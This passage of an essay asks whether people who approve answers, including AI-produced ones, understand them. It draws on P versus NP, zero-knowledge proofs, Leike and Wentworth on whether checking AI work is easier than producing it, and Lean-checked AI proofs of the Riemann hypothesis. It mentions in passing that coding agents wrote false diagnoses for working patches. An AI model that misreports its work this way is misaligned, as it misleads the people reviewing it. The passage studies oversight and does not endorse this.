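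Computer scientists describe such cases with two classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, such as the list of 300 names, that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every question in P is also in NP, because a computer that can answer a question quickly doesn't need a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every question in NP is also in P, which would mean that whenever a computer can check a "yes" quickly, some method also finds the answer quickly.

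Nobody had settled whether P equals NP by early December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether from people or machines. One of his readers replied that such confidence is hard to justify because AI might soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months.

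AI systems have already changed what researchers believe about how much work search requires. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced new algorithms for 3-SAT, the problem of setting a row of on-off switches so that they satisfy a long list of conditions. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that these would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how fast the work must grow as switches are added. There is a lot of room between exponential and polynomial growth. With n = 100 switches, 2 to the power of n is a 31-digit number and 2 to the power of the square root of n is only 1,024, yet the smaller expression still eventually outgrows every polynomial. The announced algorithms have different bounds, but the same point applies, since finding an answer can become much faster without becoming as fast as checking one.

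The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that this result lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97% to 95%. It rose to 96% in November, when both companies released proofs that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this leaves the original question open because the algebraic circuits in the proofs only add and multiply, and could be much weaker than ordinary computation.

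The P versus NP problem matters less in practice to someone approving a machine's answers than its fame suggests, because it concerns how the work grows in the worst cases. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing programs handle well the cases people care about. An apparent gap between checking and finding can also close. In the 1970s mathematicians knew how to certify that a number is prime, but they had no polynomial-time method proven to work for every number without a certificate. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one in 2002.

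### When the answer is "there isn't one"

Problems in NP are guaranteed to have a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". If no 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another, there may be no short list that confirms it. The same difficulty arises whenever someone claims that an answer is the best possible, because that means nothing better exists.

According to Eurasia Review, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden on March 18, 2003. It was 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. Anyone with the data could confirm that it visited every place once and add up its length, but this didn't show that it was the shortest route. By June researchers had established that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better one would save at most 69 units. They raised that lower bound until it met Helsgaun's figure on May 20, 2004, which proved that no shorter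 route existed. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine.

A dispatcher who approved the route in March 2003 would have approved the best one, but she would have known only that it was valid. The engineer with her Django patch is in a similar position when her tests pass. The tests show that the console works in the cases they cover, but they don't show that the patch breaks nothing else, because that depends on every other way anyone might use the code.

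### Convinced without learning why

In the factoring example, the checker at least sees the factors. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced what they called zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

People often explain the idea with two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. You want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ in colour, but he can't see any difference and suspects you are making it up. He shows you one ball in each hand, puts them behind his back, and decides at random whether to swap them. Then he shows them again and asks whether he swapped them.

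If the colours differ, you can answer correctly every time, but if they are the same, you can only guess and be right half the time. A cheat has a one in four chance of getting through two rounds, about one in a thousand of getting through ten, and one in 1,048,576 of getting through twenty. By playing more rounds, the friend can become as sure as he likes that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

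He learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The game gives him a list of swaps and correct answers, such as "swapped, swapped, left alone". He could have written such a list without you, by making up the swaps and filling in the right answers, so it can't contain any information about the colours that he didn't already have. It convinced him only because he chose the swaps in secret and you answered before he told you what he had done. It wouldn't convince anyone who wasn't there, because they couldn't tell whether he had made it up.

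Later in the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, given secure encryption, every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. Their example was colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. Suppose you have such a colouring and want to keep it secret. You shuffle the three colours at random, write each country's colour on a card, and seal the cards in envelopes. The checker picks one border and opens the envelopes for the countries on either side. She sees two different colours but learns nothing from them, because the shuffle made every pair of different colours equally likely. Then you shuffle again and reseal everything.

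If no valid colouring exists, at least one border must have a fault in every round. On a map with 100 borders, the checker has at least a one in a hundred chance of finding a fault each round, so a cheat has less than a one in a million chance of getting through 1,400 rounds undetected. The checker ends up convinced that the map can be coloured, but she still couldn't colour it herself.

### What this does to P2

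Suppose a hundred people each bring the friend a pair of balls and claim that the colours differ, but some are lying. He plays twenty rounds with each of them, accepts the honest pairs and rejects nearly every false one, all without seeing the colours that make a pair good. If P2 says that reliable selection always requires a grasp of what makes a candidate good, P2 is false.

P2 could still be true of most real approvals. Goldwasser and her colleagues designed their proofs to withhold everything except the truth of the claim, and nobody designs a patch that way. The engineer can read the whole patch and may well learn from it. The ball game proves that a person can be convinced of a claim without gaining insight into it, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

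The friend also understands why a cheat would get caught. He has to know that your correct answers would mean nothing if he swapped the balls in a pattern you could guess, or let you watch in a mirror. Similarly, an engineer who relies on tests needs some idea of what they cover. But a person can understand the check without understanding the problem, and the engineer can even leave understanding the check to a colleague whom she trusts when he says the tests are good. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes an extreme case from machine-checked mathematics, a formal proof of about 17 million lines that was certified within a day, though no human yet fully understood it.

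A defender of P2 can make a narrower claim, that people need to understand what makes a candidate good when they have no easy way to check it. Much ordinary work is like this. Nobody can check a hiring plan by arithmetic. A design for a bridge or a database has to meet requirements that its users may only discover later, and a research plan may look equally sensible whether or not it will work.

### Leike and Wentworth on whether evaluation is easier

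AI safety researchers have argued about how often answers are easy to check, because some of their plans depend on easy checking. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), defended one such plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). OpenAI hoped to have AI systems do alignment research while people evaluated the results. Leike argued that this could work because evaluating work is easier than producing it in most areas.

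NP was one of his examples, but most came from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one. A company spends far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and if those judgements were worthless, promoting anyone would be pointless. Reviewers spend hours on a research paper that took months to write, and although they disagree a good deal, they agree more often than chance would predict.

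The researcher John Wentworth disputed the general claim the same month in a post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argued that the intuition comes from thinking about problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check, so it supports the claim only for problems of that kind.

He then gave an example in which checking an answer is harder than finding one. Someone asked for a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, can write one line that prints "hello" and finishes. But she may be unable to tell whether a program that somebody else wrote will halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this for every program. For example, a short program could try one set of whole numbers after another, looking for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and stop if it found one. Until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in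 the 1990s, more than three centuries after Fermat stated it, nobody could have said for certain whether that program would ever stop.

One reply is that a checker doesn't have to accept every kind of program. She can accept only programs in a form she knows how to check. The Linux kernel does this with small programs called eBPF programs. It examines each one before running it and rejects it unless it can establish that the program will finish. It rejects some harmless programs as a result, which is a reasonable tradeoff for the assurance. An approver can likewise ask an agent for a smaller patch, or for a proof along with the answer.

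This reply works when someone can state exactly what she wants. "The program finishes" is exact, but "the plan will work" isn't, and a person who doesn't know what might go wrong doesn't know what evidence to ask for. Wentworth had made this point earlier in 2022 with portable air conditioners. A model with a single hose cools its hot parts with air from the room and blows that air out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. Buyers feel a cold breeze, never notice the problem and leave good reviews, so manufacturers have little reason to fix it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed how much difference a second hose makes, and Wentworth eventually ran an experiment on his own air conditioner to find out.

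Leike's smartphones and Wentworth's air conditioners are both consumer products, but they seem to differ in whether users would notice the flaws that matter. Leike acknowledged this problem, citing nutritional supplements, which are often poor because buyers would need a laboratory to find out what is in them. His sporting examples are also a somewhat favourable sample, since a game that spectators couldn't follow would never have drawn a crowd.

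### Getting help with the check

For the harder cases, Leike proposed having AI systems help with the evaluation. An approver may be unable to find a flaw in a long plan, but she can often confirm it if a second system points it out. The criticism then serves as a certificate, like the one for a "yes" answer to a problem in NP. Leike and several colleagues at OpenAI tested this on summaries of texts in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Written criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The researchers also found evidence that models may recognise flaws that they can't, or don't, put into words. Such a model is rather like the taster, and is less useful as a critic to an approver who needs to see the flaw for herself.

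If the critic finds nothing, however, the approver can't tell whether the plan is sound or the critic missed something. The Swedish dispatcher was in the same position before the lower bound was available.

Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed around 1990 that a checker with a fast computer and a coin to toss can satisfy herself that a logical formula has no solution by questioning a very powerful prover that she doesn't trust. As with the balls, a prover who lies will almost certainly get caught. So even a claim that something doesn't exist can be quick to check, if the checker can question the prover. But the prover may need an enormous amount of computing power, and the claim has to be an exact mathematical statement, unlike "This reorganisation has no serious drawbacks".

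Wentworth is right about the general claim, as the halting example shows. Leike's view is still plausible for many everyday tasks, particularly those where people soon feel the effects of a bad answer. Neither of them establishes whether people understand the answers they approve. A shopper may pick the better smartphone because its battery lasts longer, without knowing why it does.

### What makes a task easy to verify

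The AI researcher Jason Wei gave a more detailed account in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), which arranges tasks by how much effort they take to check compared with solving them. A sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check. Building a website like Instagram takes engineers years, but any visitor can quickly see whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. An essay full of false statements may take longer to fact-check than to write.

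Someone can change where a task falls by doing work in advance. Marking an exam is quick for a teacher who has the answer key, and checking code is quick once somebody has written good tests. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable in the way that matters for training AI:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes only seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
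- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, as well as passing or failing them.

Tests for a Django patch are fast and scale well. They track quality less well, since seven patches passed their tests but still missed part of what the developers intended. They also usually give only a pass or a fail, so the engineer can't use them to tell which of two passing patches is better.

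According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Understanding isn't one of the five properties he lists as making a task verifiable, and a computer can run such a check without anyone following the reasons behind the answer. If he is right, AI will improve fastest on the tasks where approving an answer takes the least understanding. People would then spend more of their reviewing time on the other tasks, where they must either follow the reasons or trust whoever produced the answer.

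### Tasks compared

Whether a task has a check and whether the check requires following the reasons are separate matters, as the table shows.

| Task | Is there a check? | Does the check require following the reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a number | Yes, one multiplication | No |
| Find a route within a given length | Yes, add up the distances | No |
| Show that a route is the shortest | Yes, with a matching lower bound, which may take years of computing | No, if the checker trusts the program that computed the bound |
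| Prove a theorem in a formal language | Yes, a computer checks every step | No, though someone has to know what the theorem states |
| Prove a theorem in ordinary prose | Yes, but it is slow | Yes, step by step, though a reader may still miss the main idea |
| Repair a program that has tests | In part, for the cases that the tests cover | Not for running the tests, but usually for judging what they leave out |
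| Write a factual essay | Yes for each fact, but it is slow | Not for looking up the facts, but yes for judging the argument |
| Claim that a program has no security flaw | Only if someone can state and prove exactly what "no flaw" means | Usually, since a reviewer has to work out how an attacker might get in |
| Draw up a plan or a design | Often only by carrying it out | Yes, if the approver has to decide beforehand |

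P2 is false for the tasks near the top of the table. It is most believable for those near the bottom, where an approver who chooses well has little to rely on except the reasons. But P1, the premise that approvers choose well, is hardest to establish for those same tasks. Without a check, it may take years to find out whether someone who approves plans has been approving good ones. She may also have been relying on something other than the reasons, such as the planner's reputation or the plan's confident tone.

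## Mathematical proofs that are verified before anyone understands them

For most of history people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so somebody had read every checked proof closely. In *Science and Method* (1908), Henri Poincaré asked whether checking that each step obeys the rules is enough to understand a proof. He wrote that some people are content with that, but most also want to know why the steps come in this order.

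Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows the difference between checking a proof and seeing how someone thought of it. Multiplying any finite list of primes together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of them divides it. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so at least one prime is missing from the list. For example, 2 × 3 × 7 + 1 = 43, which is a new prime. A reader can confirm every step and still wonder why anyone would think of adding 1.

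In *Understanding in Mathematics* (2024), the philosophers Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris describe what such a reader lacks. They hold that a person understands a proof when she can reconstruct a rational plan that would produce it, so that each step has a purpose. For example, Euclid needed a number that no prime on the list divides. That means a number that leaves a remainder when divided by each of those primes, and their product plus 1 does. Nobody knows whether Euclid found the proof this way, but a reconstruction only has to show how someone could have.

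This fits the view that understanding consists of abilities, because a reader who has the plan can reuse it. Apart from 2, every prime is either one more than a multiple of 4, like 5 and 13, or one less, like 3, 7 and 11. Suppose she wants to show that the "one less" primes never run out. She needs a number that must have a "one less" prime factor but isn't divisible by any prime on her list. So she multiplies the primes on her list together, multiplies the result by 4 and subtracts 1. Multiplying "one more" primes always gives a number that is one more than a multiple of 4, so at least one factor of her number must be a "one less" prime. With 3, 7 and 11 she gets 923, which is 13 × 71, and 71 is the new prime. She can also see that adding 1 instead won't work for the "one more" primes, since two "one less" primes can multiply to a number that is one more than a multiple of 4. If her list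 contains only 5, she gets 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is 3 × 7.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then took over a thousand hours to check that none of these could occur in a smallest map that needs five colours.

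The proof of the four colour theorem caused a long controversy. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston thought this had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought it showed that people wanted to understand a proof as well as know the result. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of 2005, which a computer could check down to the basic logic, supports his view. It settled any remaining doubt but gave people no new reason why four colours are enough.

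The four-colour proof is also a slightly awkward case for Hamami and Morris, because it shows that a person can understand a proof at one level and not at the next. Anyone can grasp the overall plan, which takes a couple of sentences to describe. But for each arrangement, the only reason most readers have to accept the result is that the program reported success.

Referees do sometimes remain unsure whether a long proof is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that the way greengrocers stack oranges is the tightest possible. After four years of work, twelve referees were 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then had a computer check the whole proof, which took from 2003 to 2014.

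### How Lean checks a proof

The best-known formal proofs of 2026 use Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013 while at Microsoft. He recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that people there used such tools to show that software had no bugs.

In Lean, every statement is a type, which is a sort of label for objects, and a proof of the statement is an object with that label. For example, a proof that the square of an even number is even is a function. It takes a proof that 6 is even and returns a proof that 36 is even, but it produces an error if given a proof that 7 is odd, because that proof has the wrong label. Checking a proof means checking that every object has the right label for the place where it appears. This requires no understanding of the theorem, so a computer can do it.

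People rarely write proofs in this much detail. A large program called the elaborator translates a person's or an AI's proof into a minimal language, and a small program called the kernel checks the translation step by step. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business. Lean has had bugs, like any software, so programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another.

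People still have to do some of the checking. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, lists what the kernel doesn't cover. Lean's main library of mathematics, Mathlib, relies on three standard axioms, and an author who declares a fourth is assuming something without proving it. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will accept everything built on it. Both are easy to find, because one command lists everything a theorem assumes. It is harder to make sure the formal statement matches what people meant.

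The Riemann hypothesis is a good example of what can go wrong. It concerns the zeta function, which for some values of s is the infinite sum

1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s can be a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. If the real part is greater than 1, the sum converges, and mathematicians use other formulas to extend the function to the remaining values of s. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the function is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at values of s whose real part is 1/2.

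Suppose someone copies only the infinite sum into Lean as the definition of the zeta function. Every expression in Lean must have a value, and by convention Mathlib gives the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge. The copied function would therefore be zero at s = 3/4, and the "Riemann hypothesis" stated with it would be false. The kernel would accept a short, valid disproof of that statement, but the disproof would have no bearing on Riemann's conjecture.

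In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluids can break down. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says the solution covers a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof passed Lean's check, but Superinteressante reports that mathematicians were still debating whether it answered the original question.

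### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians care about the zeros because they determine how closely a smooth formula matches the number of primes. For example, the formula predicts 78,628 primes up to a million, and there are 78,498. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at that point can't exceed about 550. A computer can easily count the primes up to a million, but the hypothesis would give the same kind of guarantee for numbers much too large to check by counting.

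On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code with it, but no readable exposition. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, and that posting an enormous unreadable text would have been inappropriate. He gave the length of that text as over 250,000 pages, a figure he later called a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

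The next day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the five main theorems relied only on the three standard axioms. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that an independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced the proof file byte for byte.

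James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the *New York Times* that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct. In the same report, which Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes at length, he warned that people have to make sure a Lean verification proves what they want it to prove. There was some protection against that problem in this case, because Alpöge used a one-line definition already in Mathlib instead of writing the statement himself. The definition came out of the project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. A separate tool confirmed that the code proved exactly the Mathlib statement.

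Somebody had to judge whether the definition matched what Riemann meant, so the people who approved this proof needed some understanding of the problem, but not of why the proof works. The mathematician Daniel Litt said the formal proof was extremely likely to be correct but that no human understood it yet. P2 fails here, as it did with the coloured balls.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

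Alpöge did much more than approve answers. As a student, he planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later and tried to learn every tool he might need. He and Claude then worked on it for about six weeks.

Their argument is based on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, which dealt with a similar problem in a simpler setting. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions certain equations can have in finite number systems, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so there can be at most 100 solutions. If the polynomial is zero ten times over at each solution, as (x − 3)² is zero twice over at 3, there can be at most 10. Mathematicians call this repetition multiplicity and detect it by differentiating. The method is hard to carry over to ordinary primes because nobody can differentiate a whole number.

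Alpöge says he started them on combining two ideas from a toy version of the problem, then guided them to the right setting to try it. That led them to look at chains of theta lifts, transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate one more degree of multiplicity. For a sum over the whole numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

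He says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, when the work relied on a branch of mathematics he had little mastery of. He warns in a footnote that where Claude was the expert, he is more or less paraphrasing a machine-written summary, which "might make zero sense".

Alpöge would probably do well on the tests of understanding for the proof's opening steps, which he could explain and adapt, but badly for many of the later steps. He originated part of the proof and took responsibility for all of it. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that he hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computing he used, so the exact division of labour is hard to establish. He also works for the company that sells Claude, and that company had gone public the day before his announcement.

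### Whether he should have released it

Brian Conrad of Stanford told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal told *Nature* that Alpöge had released something garbled and should have prepared an intelligible explanation first, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

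One good reason for this rule is that an author normally can't vouch for a proof they don't understand. The checkers largely addressed that problem here, but Conrad and Granville could still say that authors owe their readers an explanation, and that Alpöge left other people to produce it. He also made their work harder than necessary. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that he later admitted the code was "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up before posting it.

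Mathematicians have previously released proofs of their own that they didn't fully understand. Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem by him and Dustin Clausen that he wasn't completely sure of. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a request to "validate and clarify" the proof. Scholze later wrote that he hadn't understood why the argument worked until the formalization was under way. But he started with a written proof that others could read, and they had to work through it to formalize it. With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians got the formal proof first and had to look for the argument inside it.

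Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge. He borrowed an image from Litt, comparing Alpöge to someone in a library of every possible book who finds the volume with the proof and takes it off the shelf, but does not claim to have written it in the usual sense. Calegari tells his students that the goal is understanding, and he saw the release as the point when work on the Riemann hypothesis could begin.

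Readers had an incomplete human-written alternative, which Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released the same day after working on it for almost twelve years. He hadn't used AI, partly because he didn't fully trust it with his ideas. The draft is 900 pages long, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, but Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that substantive gaps remained. Masullo said it was in no state to submit.

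Masullo can presumably explain what each part of his draft is for, but nobody yet knows whether the whole argument is correct. Alpöge's proof is almost certainly correct, although he couldn't explain large parts of it when he released it. His proof is clearly more useful to someone who only needs to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but someone looking for ideas might reasonably have started with Masullo's draft.

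### Making the proof readable

Other people soon began making the code readable to mathematicians. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude's help, released two shorter versions of the proof, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and the other has about 300,000 but is easier to read. Both prove the same results.

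Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in fifteen steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of the central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 but smaller than 1,024 in size must be 0. In the proof, a similar conflict between divisibility and size eventually leads to the 1/2 in Riemann's conjecture. High divisibility seems to do the job that multiplicity did for Stepanov.

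This is the beginning of a plan in Hamami and Morris's sense, and it appeared within days of the code. But Rubinstein's longer account was still incomplete at 265 pages, because several intermediate results had no readable proofs. Two other expositions run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full.

Lean can check a proof, but no proof checker can check whether a prose explanation gives the real reasons the proof works. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn from the explanation. An AI-written one could be as misleading as the false diagnoses that coding agents wrote for working patches, and a reader has to understand the proof fairly well before she can judge an explanation of it.

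The most compact account so far also has a gap. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) derived the hypothesis from a single estimate, but stated that one arithmetic bound was "not derived here". In early December, mathematicians therefore had a formal proof that had passed every completed check, and several partial explanations.

The Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge's proof qualifies for one of its million-dollar prizes. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules predate AI, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Those rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The wait gives people time to understand the proof, although it might become generally accepted even if they don't.

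### Other AI proofs of 2026

People found it easier to explain OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem, which the company announced in May. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 gives each point well inside it sixteen, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². A neighbour can be four steps across and seven up, for example, or eight across and one down. Numbers with more such sums give even more neighbours. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a grid like this, but OpenAI's system found a counterexample.

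Mathematicians then rewrote the argument and explained it. It helped that the result was a construction, because they could look for the feature that lets it do better than the grid.

Anthropic staff asked Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis. It tried more than 600 approaches and failed, but it made progress on a related question about the zeta function. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied Claude's work to understand the new results and how they related to earlier research, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version. The zeta function result, from August, led a mathematician to a different proof.

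Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine then confirmed Claude's progress by a different, more intuitive approach and extended it. In Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis still led to a*, he compares Claude to big machines that dig a treasure out of an archaeological site. People dig more carefully, he says, because they want to know how the treasure came to be there. Lamzouri didn't reconstruct Claude's proof, but extending the result is strong evidence that he understands it.

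Few people can study hundreds of proofs this closely. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematics by an unreleased model. OpenAI's index lists 721 manuscripts, according to News.at's *Mathematik und KI*, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Lean had checked about 42% of the main results. OpenAI acknowledged that the others might contain errors, and it withdrew three papers the day after release, following an internal review.

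About 58% of the main results therefore still needed ordinary refereeing. Calegari found some outstanding ideas in the collection but thought the papers were badly written, didn't credit earlier work properly and were in some cases wrong.

### Digesting a proof

The mathematician Terence Tao accepts the value of formal checking. De Moura says that when people write to Tao claiming to have proved a conjecture, he tells them to check the proof in Lean first. But Tao also thinks people need time to digest a proof, for reasons related to why they wanted it.

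In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Maynard said that basically nobody doubted the hypothesis and that people wanted to know why it was true. If so, a certificate that a proof is correct confirms what most mathematicians already believed. They get the new mathematics only when somebody extracts it from the proof and shows how to use it elsewhere.

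Tao noted that the Riemann proof at least has a human author whom people can consult. This is an advantage over the October manuscripts, but a limited one, because Alpöge is still trying to learn the later parts himself.

Digesting a proof takes a lot of work, but mathematicians have traditionally given most of the credit to whoever proves a result first. In a guest post on Tao's blog, Calegari proposed that mathematicians judge every paper as if its authors had used AI, and require them to explain why the result is interesting and how it relates to the rest of the subject. Journals would give more weight to exposition and ideas, and universities would base hiring less on publication lists and more on conversations with candidates. These proposals are sensible if proofs are becoming easy to produce. Talking to a mathematician can also reveal more about what she understands than counting her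 papers.

### Using a result before anyone understands it

The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. The comparison fairly describes what a mathematician would miss, but some people only need the result.

Number theorists have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version. Alpöge's proof covers the version for Dirichlet functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes of a particular form, such as those one less than a multiple of 4. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the checks cover all of these functions but no broader class. Any theorem that assumed only the Dirichlet version now holds without that assumption.

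One of them concerns testing whether a number is prime. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a test that runs a simple calculation with 2, then 3, then 4, up to a limit. A prime passes every time. If the generalised hypothesis is true, any odd number that isn't prime fails at least once before the limit, which is about 954,000 for a 300-digit number. Without the hypothesis, nobody could prove that such a low limit was enough. The 2002 method of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena doesn't need the hypothesis, but it is slower. Programmers can now use Miller's test with full mathematical backing without knowing what a theta lift is.

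Mathematicians can also use a result to correct mistakes before anyone has digested it. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge, in an earlier proof, used AI to find an object that an influential 1996 paper had seemed to rule out. Mathematicians now think the paper is wrong, and they could reach that conclusion when the effort to digest the proof had "just begun", as the mathematician Abouzaid put it.

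These benefits come from the statement alone, so they are limited to the cases it covers. Extending it requires a person or AI system that can adapt the method. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension to some of the Dedekind zeta functions, which are the counterparts of zeta for larger number systems. Root.cz reports that the code compiles but relies on three extra axioms, which stand in for theorems from the literature. Someone still has to confirm that each axiom matches its theorem.

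## Whether understanding requires having made the answer

Under Q1, the first premise of the argument against approvers, understanding includes the ability to produce and adapt answers. An older and stronger claim is that a person fully understands only what she has made. If that were true, nobody who approves a machine's answer would understand it, however closely she read it. This is hard to believe of someone like Lamzouri, who took Claude's result on the zeta function and extended it by his own route. But this older claim has had serious defenders, and their reasons are also relevant to Q1.

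### Vico and Feynman

In 1710 the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico wrote that the true and the made are interchangeable. According to Daboin's *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*, he wanted this principle to answer scepticism and give the sciences a new foundation. Mathematics was one of his main examples. *The New Science of Giambattista Vico* explains that he thought people can know mathematical truths because people made them. A geometer defines the circle herself, so she knows what went into it. Descartes, by contrast, had thought people could be certain of mathematical truths because they are unchanging and independent of us. Vico believed that only God knows nature completely, because God made it. Physicists get closest when they run experiments, because they make a small piece of nature happen themselves.

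Vico later applied the principle to history, which people also made. No historian made the Roman Republic, but Vico argued that historians have the same kind of mind as the people they study and can work out from their own how those people might have thought. So even Vico allowed that a person could understand what others had made, if she could make it again in thought. A reader can do this with Euclid. She can also try it with Claude's theta lifts by looking for a route a person would take to them, but she can't assume that Claude took such a route.

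The physicist Richard Feynman left this line on his last blackboard at Caltech before he died in 1988: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology* reports that synthetic biologists quote it more than anything else he said. By this standard, understanding something requires being able to create it, but not having done so. McGill Library's *Know how to solve every problem that has been solved* takes its title from another line on the same board. Other people had usually solved those problems first, which evidently didn't bother Feynman as long as he could solve them too.

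### Sugar in the coffee

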